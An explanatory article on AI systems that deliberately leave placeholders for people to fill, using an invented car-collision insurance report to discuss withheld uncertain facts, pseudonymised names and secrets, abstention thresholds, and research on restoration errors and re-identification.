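# When AI deliberately leaves gaps for humans to fill in

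## What does it mean for an AI to leave a gap on purpose?

Designers build some AI systems to write most of a document, or carry out most of a task, and leave out particular pieces of information that a person must then supply. Each missing piece is a gap, and the visible mark in its place is a placeholder. Leaving gaps can keep a system from inventing facts it does not have, and it can keep names and passwords away from software that does not need them. It also makes the result depend on what the person enters. Police already use one such system, Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers replace bracketed [INSERT] statements in the reports it drafts.

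An invented case shows the parts. Two cars collide at a junction, and a woman waiting at a bus stop sees it happen. An insurance company records telephone interviews with both drivers and with the witness, and an AI system turns the recordings into a draft report, which a claims handler has to complete. The main passage of the draft runs:

> [PERSON_1] was driving north on Mill Road at about [INSERT speed] when [PERSON_2] turned out of the side street. [PERSON_3] saw the collision from the bus stop. [PERSON_2] holds driving licence [LICENCE_1].

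The northbound driver is Janet Doyle, the driver who pulled out is Peter Lund, and the witness is Ruth Amsel. None of these names appears in the draft. It has six placeholders for five missing pieces of information, because the placeholder for Lund appears twice. There are three kinds of reasons for leaving this information out.

### Three reasons for a gap

The names are a case of identity withheld. A model can describe the crash without knowing that the northbound driver was Janet Doyle. The insurer would rather not send her name to an outside AI company, so its software replaced each name with a label before the interviews reached the model. The insurer keeps a list that links each label to a name, so the right answer is known and the handler only has to match labels to people correctly.

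The missing speed is an example of withholding an uncertain fact. Doyle said in her interview that she was driving at thirty miles an hour, while Amsel thought it was nearer forty-five. A language model told to produce a complete report could easily present one of these figures, or something in between, as established fact. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a working system that avoids this problem when drafting bids for public contracts in Australia and New Zealand. In the cells for prices, it puts a placeholder for a human decision instead of making up a number. This example stretches the category a little, because a bid's price may not exist until somebody decides on it. Whoever fills a gap of this kind may have to look something up, weigh two accounts or make a decision, and sometimes the honest entry is "unknown".

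The licence number is withheld because it is sensitive. Lund read it out clearly and the model would probably have copied it correctly, but the harm would lie in the number passing through the model at all, and perhaps ending up in its provider's records. Passwords are the more familiar example. ChatGPT can operate a web browser that runs on a remote computer, and when a site requires a login, the user types a username and password into a secure form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, these go directly to the remote browser, the model cannot see them, and the task can resume once the user has signed in. An older product, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, kept passwords from the model in a different way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page describes an agent that paused at a login, let the user take over its browser, and captured no screenshots in the meantime. In both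 products, the gap is in the middle of a task rather than in a document, and the AI system carries on afterwards.

The reason for an omission determines which kind of gap it is, whatever type of information is missing. If a passing lorry had drowned out the witness's surname on the recording, the blank would be an uncertain fact withheld, even though the missing item is a name. An insurer might leave out a licence number for two reasons at once, one being that it identifies its holder. The reason also determines what the person filling the gap has to do. A handler who guesses a missing speed makes the error the gap was meant to prevent, while a handler filling in a label can consult a list and doesn't need to guess.

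### From the omission to the finished text

All these designs share six steps. Designers and software handle the first three, and then comes the handoff, when the AI system passes the unfinished output to the person who completes it. (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more narrowly. There, a handoff failure is a failed attempt to transfer control to a human after someone has noticed a problem. In the collision report, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the transfer is planned.) Each step can fail in its own way.

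1. The system, or a rule that its designers wrote, chooses what to omit. A rule can cover every licence number in advance, while a disputed speed calls for some estimate of how well the interviews support a figure. The choice fails when the system fills a field, meaning a slot that takes one value, which it should have left blank. This is hard to spot, since nobody goes looking for a placeholder that is not there.

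2. The system marks the place. A numbered label such as [PERSON_2] does more than an empty line would, because it shows that the driver who turned out and the holder of the licence are the same man. The mark fails if people read past it, and the report goes to the other driver's insurer with "[INSERT speed]" still in it.

3. The draft gives the person enough context to know what belongs in the blank. Here the invented report is rather poor. Doyle's speed before she braked and her speed at the moment of impact are different numbers, and a handler could enter either of them in good faith.

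4. The person finds the answer, whether in the recordings, in the insurer's list of names or by ringing the witness back. Sometimes there is no answer to find. If a handler with forty other files open then types in a likely figure, the report contains an invented fact after all, and this time a human being invented it.

5. The person enters the answer. Anyone who copies a long licence number by hand can transpose two digits.

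6. A person or a program checks the finished text. Software can apply a hard stop, which is a rule that blocks the next step until a condition is met, for instance that no placeholder remains. Such a check fails when every placeholder has gone and the wrong names have replaced them.

The last step matters more for some gaps than for others. A website rejects a password that doesn't match its records, so a mistake in the fifth step usually shows up within seconds. The collision report has no such check. Its first sentence is grammatical with either Lund's name or Doyle's, so the grammar wouldn't reveal a mix-up.

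### Omissions, refusals, warnings and reviews

Most information missing from a draft is not a gap in the sense used here. Yu and colleagues compared their system's answers with a bid that people had written for the same contract. For every item that appeared only in the human bid, they checked whether the system's source files contained its substance. Some items, such as subcontractors' business registration numbers, were nowhere in the files. Others were in the files, but the system had not used them. Nothing in the drafts marked either kind of omission, so a reader could find them only by already knowing what should be there.

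A deliberate gap needs a placeholder as well as a decision to leave something out. In one reported case, an organisation had stopped naming a certain subcontractor, and a standing rule required the system to omit the name. The language model judging the answer then marked it down for not listing the subcontractors. The omission was intentional, but it looked like a lapse because nothing stood in the name's place.

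Refusal is closer to leaving a gap on purpose. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on language models, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals on grounds of harm. A narrower sense, in which a model gives no answer because it may be wrong, is more relevant to gaps. Leaving the speed blank is abstention in this sense, but it is limited to one field, and the model still drafts the rest of the report. A model that refused the whole report because two people disagreed about a speed would avoid the same error, but the handler would have to write everything from scratch. The other two kinds of gap are hardly abstention at all, because doubt plays no part in leaving out Lund's name or his licence number.

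The survey also counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a way of abstaining, but in a working document this differs considerably from leaving a blank. Suppose the draft had put Doyle's speed at "about forty-five miles an hour (unconfirmed)". The figure would stay in the report unless somebody removed it, and a busy colleague summarising the report might well copy the number and leave out "unconfirmed". A blank avoids that risk, but it also gives the handler less help, which is a drawback when the uncertain figure would have been right.

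When people speak of keeping a human in charge, they most often mean that a human reviews a finished draft. The EU's AI Act requires something similar for systems it classes as high-risk. Under its human oversight rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page, the people in charge must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Nearly all of these powers apply to something the system has already produced. A draft stands as it is if the reviewer does nothing, whereas the report in the collision case stays visibly incomplete until the handler acts, and a hard stop would prevent it from going out. The gap makes one act of attention necessary to finish the work. The two arrangements can also be combined, and the sixth step could sensibly be an ordinary review.

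### Two hopes and a worry

The case against relying on review alone rests largely on automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The AI Act names the same tendency and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Psychologists studied it well before current AI, in aviation among other fields. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow the machine's direction. In the collision case, if Amsel mentioned rain but the draft does not, a handler who fails to notice makes an omission error. If the draft has Lund turning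 left and the handler approves it although Lund said "right" on the recording, the handler makes a commission error.

People do this for understandable reasons. They overlook cues that something is wrong, or they trust the system's judgement over their own. The safety report also cites a general human preference for mental shortcuts. All three can easily affect someone reading a fluent, complete draft.

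Leaving gaps is meant to reduce invented facts and leaks, and to make people pay more attention. The first benefit follows almost by definition for fields that do stay blank, because an empty field contains no invented speed and a model that never received a licence number cannot disclose it. The second is much less certain because it depends on human behaviour. The hope is that people will return to the text, and perhaps to its source, to complete a blank. Police Magazine, reporting what Axon said about its product, lists the placeholders under "controls to ensure proofreading". But a placeholder shows people where their help is needed, and they can easily conclude that the rest of the page needs none. The handler might fill in every blank carefully and never check the sentence about Lund's left turn.

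It is hard to tell whether either hope comes true, because gaps are usually introduced along with other measures. The record of the whole system, good or bad, is then only indirect evidence about the gap. For example, OpenAI's sign-in form comes with a second model that checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing, and with a preview of the form that the user can inspect. If few people lost passwords through the form, any of these parts might be the reason. The same problem arises when an insurer introduces placeholders together with new training and a signature at the bottom of the page.

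The central worry is that the person will make errors that the machine would not have made. Wang and colleagues note that when companies add approval steps to AI agents, people can end up approving without checking. People can fill gaps just as carelessly, and in doing so they write part of the content. The error that deserves most attention is wrong-entity attribution, in which a true or plausible statement is attached to the wrong person, record or object. Suppose the handler misreads the list of names by one line and swaps the two drivers. The report now has Lund driving north along Mill Road and Doyle turning out in front of him. An invented speed would have put one doubtful number into the file. The swap leaves clean prose with no placeholder in it, but it reverses the drivers' roles and could make the wrong one liable for the damage.

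## How does a system decide which facts to leave blank?

A fixed rule can remove every licence number, but for facts like the disputed speed in the collision report, the system has to estimate how well its sources support an answer in each field. Researchers call this selective prediction, in which the model answers where it is likely to be right and abstains elsewhere.

### A value or "not stated"

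In *BatteryLake*, Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026) define the task formally. They wanted to make public data on ageing batteries easier to use. The data files often lack basic facts, such as a battery's chemistry or rated capacity, which may appear only on a web page or in a published paper. A language model reads those documents and fills in a form. For each field f, it returns (f, v, e, s, c), where v is either a value or the symbol ⊥, which the form displays as "source page not stated". The evidence e is a word-for-word passage, s identifies the document it came from, and c is a confidence score between 0 and 1. If v is a value, the passage must appear in the document and support v.

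In the collision report, the record for Lund's manoeuvre might contain the value "right", his words "I was turning right onto Mill Road", a reference to his interview, and a confidence of 0.95. A handler who doubts the entry can go straight to the passage.

To score such a form, someone who has read the sources carefully writes down the correct entry v* for every field. That entry can itself be ⊥, since some facts appear nowhere. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

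- A correct value: v and v* are the same value. Lund said he turned right, and the form has "right".
- A wrong value: the sources contain one value and the form has another, such as "left".
- A correct blank: v and v* are both ⊥. Nobody mentioned the road surface, and the form leaves it blank.
- An invented value: v is a value although v* is ⊥. Nobody mentioned the road surface, and the form has "dry".

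The list leaves out missed values, where the sources contain the answer but the model returns ⊥. These need counting too, since a system that left every field blank would never produce a wrong or invented value. The disputed speed doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because two people stated different speeds. When documents conflict in BatteryLake, the system shows a reviewer both values and the passages they came from.

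### What a stricter threshold costs

Coverage is the share of fields that the model fills itself, P(v ≠ ⊥). The error rate is the share of those filled values that are wrong or invented, P(v ≠ v* | v ≠ ⊥). Zhu and colleagues want the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. They balance the two with a confidence threshold. The system accepts values that score at or above it and sends the rest to a person.

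Suppose an insurer's form has 100 fields, and the interviews contain the answers to 80 of them. The figures below are made up, and every field under the threshold counts as a blank.

| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 74 | 58 |
| Wrong values | 4 | 1 |
| Invented values | 7 | 1 |
| Correct blanks | 13 | 19 |
| Missed values | 2 | 21 |
| Coverage | 85% | 60% |
| Error rate among filled fields | 12.9% (11 of 85) | 3.3% (2 of 60) |

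The stricter threshold keeps nine errors out of the report. It also creates 25 more blanks, and for 16 of them the handler has to look up a fact that the model had already got right. Whether the stricter threshold is worth using depends on how often handlers fill blanks wrongly, which has to be measured separately. Zhu and colleagues calculate the remaining errors (11 and 2 per hundred fields in this example) by multiplying coverage by the error rate, a simplification that assumes the human reviewer is always right.

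This works only if correct values tend to score higher than errors. If errors scored just as high, cutting the filled fields from 85 to 60 would discard both in equal proportion, leaving about eight errors among the 60 and an error rate still close to 13%. A designer who wants to read 0.9 as "right nine times in ten" also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequency of correct answers. Designers can check this by running the system on documents for which people have already established the answers.

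The threshold can vary from fact to fact. BatteryLake sets a strict one for a battery's chemistry and capacity, so that people nearly always review them, and a looser one for descriptive details. An insurer could likewise set a strict threshold for who turned into whose path and a looser one for the weather.

However, BatteryLake is only partly an example of leaving gaps. The reviewer still sees a value that scores below the threshold and can confirm it with a click, and only ⊥ leaves the field empty. The paper gives no measured error rates for the extraction, so its contribution here is the framework.

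*Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads photographs of food packaging and decides whether a product meets the criteria for a warning label under draft South African rules. It decides only when it has recovered all the evidence the rules call for, and it uses no confidence score. People examined the photographs of 65 products and could determine the right answer for 60. The software decided 31 of those 60 (51.7% coverage) and got 30 right, an error rate of about 3%.

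The researchers then had a second model, which can read images, look again at the unclear parts of the undecided packages. The software could now decide 39 products, 38 of them correctly, which raised coverage to 65.0% without any new mistakes. Better evidence can therefore ease the trade-off in the table, letting a system fill more fields at the same standard. With only 39 decisions, though, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 87% to 99.5%.

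These figures count decisions about products, and the individual facts behind those decisions were much less reliable. Of the 61 usable nutrition values that the second model supplied for checking, only 47 were right. For one packet of split peas, it read 0.7 grams of sugar per 100 grams where the label had 2.7. Both numbers are far below the 10-gram limit, so the decision was correct and the evaluation counted the product as a success. But anyone who copied the sugar figure into another document would have copied an error.

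### Instructions, scores, checks and training

The easiest way to get a model to leave blanks is to tell it that it may. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested how well this works. They simulated a month in the lives of 480 fictional people and produced five records of each month, each distorted in a different way. For example, the planner entries were too optimistic, and the device data had gaps. Language models read the records and answered questions about topics such as sleep and exercise, choosing from three or four options or replying SKIP.

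The language models rarely skipped questions. GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5–8% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 skipped fewer than 2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none. The best-scoring language model answered 95.4% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right. More than a quarter of its answers were wrong, even though it could have skipped any question.

Yang and colleagues compared this with a statistical program that answered only when its best answer was far enough ahead of the alternatives. The program had learned from labelled examples how each kind of record tends to mislead. The researchers set the threshold using a separate group of fictional people, treating a wrong answer as worse than a skip. The program answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. Per hundred questions, that is about 67 right answers and 12 wrong ones, compared with 68 right and 28 wrong for the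 best language model.

The threshold doesn't account for all of that difference. The program was more accurate even when it had to answer everything (80.3%, against 70.0% for the best language model), and its training examples came from the same simulated world as the test. Skipping reduced its wrong answers from about 20 per hundred to 12, but also removed 13 or 14 right ones. Still, the program's designer could adjust the threshold. A language model's bare SKIP comes without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust when the model skips too rarely.

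A system can also let the model answer and remove unsupported answers afterwards. BatteryLake instructs its model to quote a passage for every value and forbids it to infer a battery's chemistry from a dataset's name. Software then searches the source for each quotation and blanks the field if the quotation isn't there. This check can't detect when a real quotation fails to support the value.

*A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (Achkar, Gollub and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts facts about method from systematic reviews, which are papers that gather and assess the existing studies on a question. One model proposes a value with a quotation, software looks for the quotation in the text, and a second model judges whether the quotation supports the value. If either test fails, the system empties the field. It then asks the first model once more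 about every empty field and applies the same tests to the new answers.

The researchers compared 60 of the resulting records with the original papers by hand. When most of a record's fields were empty, the blanks were usually right, because the document was a correction notice or a supplement with no methods in it. But in many of the partly filled records, the first model had found the correct information and the checks had then deleted it, typically because it was spread over several sentences or needed light rewording. The paper doesn't give a count of these deletions, so the number of correct values lost for each error removed is unknown.

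This problem would be especially likely in interviews. If the interviewer asked Doyle "Were you over thirty?" and she answered "No, right on it", no single sentence would contain her speed. A strict check could delete the correct value, and the handler would see the same blank as if the subject had never come up.

Blanks can also appear because the model never saw the relevant passage. In *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 questions about each of 300 company sustainability reports. Because the reports are long, software first selected passages for the model to read. The researchers changed only the length and number of these passages. The share of questions with a usable answer rose from 48.7% with the least text to 73.2% with the most. In such a system, "not stated" means "not stated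 in the passages the software selected", which is a much weaker claim than readers are likely to assume.

Filling in more fields does not necessarily mean getting more of them right. Kazemi and colleagues had three other models check 30 of the answers against the reports. At least two of the checkers gave the same verdict on 25 answers: 6 were correct, 3 partly correct, 10 incorrect and 6 impossible to verify. The sample is too small and the checkers too fallible to give an error rate, but the results are a reason not to treat coverage as a measure of quality.

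There is less evidence about how well it works to train a model to abstain, though this would seem the most thorough solution because the blank would then come from the model's ordinary behaviour. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, cite earlier research which found that common training methods encourage models to answer when they are uncertain, and that further training in step-by-step reasoning makes abstention worse. Their own experiments show that extra training can shift the tendency in either direction. They asked models about terms and names that do not exist, so any informative answer had to be invented. MedGemma, a medical model, answered 47% of such questions about medical terms, while the general model it was compared with answered 90%. The effect was reversed for SaulLM, a legal model, which answered 90% while its general counterpart answered 64%. Both models were developed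 for specialist knowledge, and nobody could have predicted from that aim how abstention would change.

The test, PhantomBench, contains 62,411 of these non-existent things, and Jung and Gonen used it on 23 models. Among the six they ran on the whole collection, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B invented answers least often, in 7.3% and 9.1% of cases. These two also declined relatively often when the question was about something common and real. Part of their good result may therefore reflect a general tendency to decline, which a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions can't detect. On a form, a model with that tendency would leave blank some fields that it could have filled.

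The wording of a question also matters. When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether a made-up thing existed, the six models accepted it 16.2% of the time. When they asked what it meant, the models accepted it 33.4% of the time. The gap was wider in some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted about 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about 42% when asked what they meant. Forms may well have the same effect, although Jung and Gonen didn't test them. A field labelled "date of previous claim" implies that there was a previous claim, so it would probably be safer to ask first whether there was one.

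### How often do leading models guess?

Many of the models in these studies are small or have since been overtaken. For leading models, the most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a quiz run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, describes 3,000 private, open-ended questions that models answer without tools. Besides accuracy, the firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

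Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later OpenAI released two new models, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra thus guessed more readily than GPT-6 Astra. Scores from before October are not comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had just revised the questions, removing some that had become too easy or were already public.

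The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Out of a hundred questions, the Gemini model Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong and declines 50, while Carbon, the other Gemini model, gets 58 right and 5 wrong and declines 37. Carbon knows more but also guesses more, so coverage rises from about 50% to 63%, and the error rate among the answers rises from about 4% to 7%. Argon might still be the better choice for a form on which every wrong entry does serious harm.

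The quiz tests what models can recall, whereas the insurer's system works from recorded interviews. A model that guesses freely in the quiz may guess much less when it has a transcript and is told to quote from it. The figures still show that a designer can't count on a leading model to leave a blank without being told to, and that replacing a model with its successor can change the number of blanks.

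### Mistakes without a warning sign

Every method described so far leaves a blank only when there is some sign of trouble, whether a low score, a missing quotation or an objection from a second model, so errors that produce no such sign get through. In the invented form, two errors remain at the threshold of 0.9. The model's confidence in both was at least 0.9, and a reader can't tell them apart from the 58 correct values. A higher threshold might remove them, but any errors that remained would be the ones the model was most confident about.

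Quotations don't solve this. Suppose the speech recognition software heard "thirteen" when Doyle said "thirty". The transcript would contain the words "I was doing thirteen", the quotation would match it, and a second model would also classify the passage as supporting the value. Or suppose the insurer had not yet interviewed Amsel. The field would contain Doyle's estimate of her speed, correctly quoted, with nothing to suggest that a witness would dispute it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect when a source is wrong. Recording where each value came from at least lets people trace the mistake later.

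A model that declines to answer may still add something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and checked the specific claims that some of them made about related things. In 17% of the replies, they found information that was incorrect or referred to something that didn't exist. Software that accepts only a value or ⊥ in each field avoids this, but a draft in ordinary prose could leave the speed blank and still describe Doyle as "braking hard".

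The one wrong decision in the food-label study shows how a confident error can survive a second round of checking. In the first round, the software wrongly marked a product as meeting the criteria for a warning. The second model checked only products that the first round had left undecided, so it skipped this one and the false warning remained.

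## How are names and secret values withheld, and how do they get back in?

Janet Doyle's name is missing from the collision report for a different reason than the disputed speed. The insurer knows her name, but its software removed it before the model read the interviews, so the omission doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Errors can occur if the software fails to remove a name before sending the text to the model, or puts the wrong name back afterward.

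### From a name to a label and back

Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details with stand-ins while keeping a separate key that links each stand-in to its original. The first step is to find those details. Licence and card numbers follow fixed patterns, and many official numbers contain check digits that a program can test, so simple rules catch most of them. Names follow no pattern, so finding them usually takes a model trained for the purpose, which has to recognise "Mrs Doyle", "Janet" and a misspelt "Doyel" as mentions of someone whose name must be removed.

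The software then gives each person one label and uses it everywhere. [PERSON_2] has to stand for Lund in his own interview, in Doyle's and in Amsel's, or the model can't work out that all three are talking about the same man. The key stays on the insurer's computers. Only the masked interviews go to the outside company, whose model writes a draft with the labels in it. When the draft comes back, the last step, restoration, replaces the stand-ins with the original details.

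A program restores masked details by search and replace. It finds [PERSON_2], looks it up and writes "Peter Lund", and it is equally reliable on the first placeholder and the fortieth. A claims handler doing the same job by hand is slower, and may mistype a number or confuse two masked people, but can notice when the model has used the wrong placeholder. If the model wrote that [PERSON_2] was waiting at the bus stop when it should have been the witness, a handler might well notice the mistake, while the program would insert Lund's name anyway.

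The choice also determines whether anything is handed off to a person. When software restores everything, the name is missing only from the text the model processes, and the handler receives a report that looks finished. Nearly all measurements of restoration come from systems of this kind. They show how often labels come through a model intact, but not how often people fill them in correctly.

### A test in English and Russian

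The most detailed of these measurements dates from October 2026. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five existing tools for finding personal details, a basic pattern-matching program, and a new program called pii-roundtrip. Beskorovainyi built pii-roundtrip on the two strongest of the five tools, and so had an interest in the result. To make the test checkable, Beskorovainyi published the final set of documents, the pass marks and the scoring rules before running any of the programs on the documents, and promised to report the outcome whatever it was.

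All the documents were artificial. A generator produced 1,000 in each language, including contracts, business letters and hospital discharge summaries, and added typing errors and odd number formats to about four in ten. In the worst cases, an identifying number was written out in words or had one wrong digit.

The best existing tool left at least one complete name, number or other detail visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. Each document contained between 26 and 30 such details on average, so a tool could find most of them and still leave one visible. GLiNER Guard, the leading English tool, found about 95% of the identifying numbers. pii-roundtrip left a complete detail visible in only 0.3% of the Russian documents and 0.2% of the English ones. But the test favored pii-roundtrip, because Beskorovainyi had improved it over six earlier rounds of documents from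 the same generator, while the existing tools ran with their ordinary settings. Nobody has yet shown that it does as well on real letters and contracts.

To test restoration, Beskorovainyi gave masked documents to two models small enough to run on a single desktop computer, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion). Each model wrote a summary of every document and a letter in reply, which came to 760 answers per language. The program then put the original details back. The pass mark was 99% for all placeholders and also for names alone. The percentages below are for whichever model did worse.

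| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| All placeholders restored correctly | 99.99% | 98.86% |
| Name placeholders restored correctly | 99.97% | 94.58% |
| Placeholders invented by the models | 21 | 85 |

English passed on both counts. The models altered 65 of the English placeholders, and the program recognised and restored every one. In Russian, the figure for all placeholders was too close to 99% to call, and the figure for names clearly failed. Names made up about a fifth of the Russian placeholders but accounted for all 288 failures. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name, which the overall rate alone would not show.

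Grammar caused most of the failures. A Russian name changes its ending with its role in the sentence, so a letter to Kharitonov goes to "Kharitonovu" and a letter from him comes from "Kharitonova". A placeholder has no ending, so the program has to infer the right one from the surrounding words. It used a component of pii-guard, one of the two tools it is built on, to do this. Beskorovainyi read all 289 failures in the two languages. In 188 of them this component had produced a wrong form of the surname, often a plural such as "Kharitony", and in 11 more the new program's own code for endings had made the error. In 82 cases the name was already wrong in the key, for example "Timofya" where the document had Timofey. The other eight, including the single English failure, were scoring mistakes. A Russian speaker filling in the names by hand would hardly ever get these endings wrong, which is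 one of the few clear arguments for restoring names by hand.

The previous version of the program passed its test even though 151 of 1,097 Russian names were wrong in the key. The test missed these errors because the scoring software compared each restored name with the key. If the key contained "Abramy" for Abramov and "Abramy" came back, the software counted a success. Beskorovainyi then corrected most of the stored surnames and changed the scoring to compare restored names with the original document. The number of wrong entries fell to 30 of 1,027. Under the old scoring, the final Russian test would have shown a restoration rate of 99.8% or 99.9%.

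Even the improved scoring counts a name as restored if it appears anywhere in the finished text, whether or not it is in the right place. This matters a good deal for the collision report, because a version that swapped Doyle and Lund throughout would pass.

The program can also create such a mix-up before the text reaches the model. An early version gave people with the same surname a single label, which turned a landlord and a tenant into one party. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak, because the user is unlikely to notice it. The program now also compares first names, initials and gender, and gives an ambiguous mention its own label. This is safer than merging two people, but one person may end up with two labels, and the model may then write about them as two people.

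All 106 invented placeholders came from Qwen. In the examples that Beskorovainyi kept, most were the label [ORG_2], which the model wrote in replies to Russian certificates when the reply called for an organisation that the certificate had not named. The key has no entry for such a label, so no program can restore it, and it stays in the finished letter, where it looks just like a deliberate gap. A clerk who searches the key for it then has to decide whether an organisation belongs there at all. The restoration rates in the table exclude these cases.

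Sometimes the model drops the placeholders instead. When Qwen worked with pii-guard's own placeholders and instructions, 25 of its 40 answers contained none. It had described the people in words or left them out, so a restoration program would have nothing to replace.

### When a placeholder comes back altered

Models make small changes to placeholders, so a program that restores the original values needs a rule for handling those changes. In one of Beskorovainyi's tests, Gemma copied 29 of pii-guard's placeholders into a single answer but dropped the closing slash from each. pii-guard accepts only exact copies, so it restored none of the 29. A more tolerant program restored them all because each placeholder's type and number were still readable.

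Tolerating altered placeholders also carries a risk, because at some point the program is guessing which name to restore. Suppose the draft came back with [DRIVER_1] in it. This might be an altered form of [PERSON_1], who is Doyle, or the model's own label for the first driver it mentioned, who could be Lund.

*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that masks text on the user's computer before sending it to a model elsewhere. For each placeholder, the computer keeps a private entry with the original words and some information about their type. When an answer returns, the program restores the original words only if the placeholder matches an entry and is consistent with the information stored there. A placeholder that the model has rewritten or invented stays unresolved, however much it resembles a real one. This rule is meant to prevent such placeholders from bringing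 someone's private details into the text.

This seems the better rule for a report in which names decide who pays. A handler can resolve a leftover [DRIVER_1] in a minute with the recordings, but if the program guesses wrong, nothing in the sentence shows that it names the wrong driver. The extra work would probably be small, since in the English part of Beskorovainyi's test, a strict program would have left at most 65 altered placeholders for people to fill across 760 answers.

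The rule can do less about placeholders that the model leaves out. Gu and colleagues count these as unresolved too, but the reader of the finished text sees nothing unusual. If the model dropped [PERSON_3], the report would not mention the witness, and a hard stop that searches for leftover brackets would let the report through. A program could list the labels in the key that are missing from the draft, but a good summary also leaves people out, so somebody would have to judge each case.

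### What the model loses

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder a text is to work with when it is masked. They took 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests and asked five models each one twice, once as written and once with names, places and other details replaced by numbered labels. Software restored the details in the answers before scoring. The five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are well behind current ones, so the pattern of results is more informative than the exact scores.

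Average scores fell for every model. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest drop, at 6.9 percentage points, while the weakest model, Teuken-7B, dropped only 2.3 points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that capable models rely more on information about who and what a text is about. That may be right, but Teuken-7B's scores also had less room to fall, because it scored almost zero on two of the tests before any masking.

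The type of task made a much bigger difference. On RGB, a test in which models answer questions from supplied documents, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models lost between 22 and 44 points. On MUSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with or without the masking. The texts in both tests are full of names, so the amount of masking can't explain the contrast. The scores probably differ because following a story only requires keeping the characters apart, which numbered labels allow, while answering a question about documents often depends on what a particular name refers to. Drafting the collision report is closer to the story task, since the model has to keep the two drivers distinct but doesn't need the name Janet Doyle to do so.

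The model needs other details to answer correctly. In one question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model correctly answered that it had gained value. When labels replaced the two amounts, the model answered that the euro had fallen. In another question, about solar eclipses, the masking software treated the Earth and the Sun as places that needed protection, and the model answered incorrectly. An insurer that masked every number in the interviews would keep the model from detecting that Doyle's thirty miles an hour conflicts with Amsel's forty-five.

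Masking names improved the scores of four of the five models on one test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suspect that familiar names call up false associations from a model's training. They also warn against reading too much into single improvements. In one medical question where the score went up, the masking had hidden three of the four possible answers.

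The form of the label also matters. On the MUSR stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with unnumbered category labels such as "[CITY]", and 0.52 when the same mark replaced every withheld item. If both drivers become "[REDACTED]", readers can no longer tell which of them turned. Telling the model that its input had been anonymised made no noticeable difference.

### Why removing a name may not hide a person

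If Amsel had mentioned in her interview that she taught the cello at the school on Mill Road, the label [PERSON_3] would do little to conceal her from anyone who knew the area. For this reason, European data protection law still applies to pseudonymised data.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured the risk that people can still be re-identified after software has anonymised a text. They generated texts about fictional people whose characteristics came from real US census records, and ran the texts through twelve anonymisation tools. An AI model then tried to recover the hidden details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered information such as a name or telephone number, or if the other details it recovered would fit fewer than five people in the United States.

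On average, this happened for 44% of the texts that gave the details in a standard form and 69% of those that used slang or unusual formatting. In the first group, the tools had removed most of the names and numbers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of ordinary facts, such as a date of birth together with a state and an occupation. Where the texts only hinted at such facts, the tools barely helped, reducing the share of people the model re-identified from 32% to 28%. Krčo and colleagues had chosen people who were easy to single out, so these percentages would be lower for the general population.

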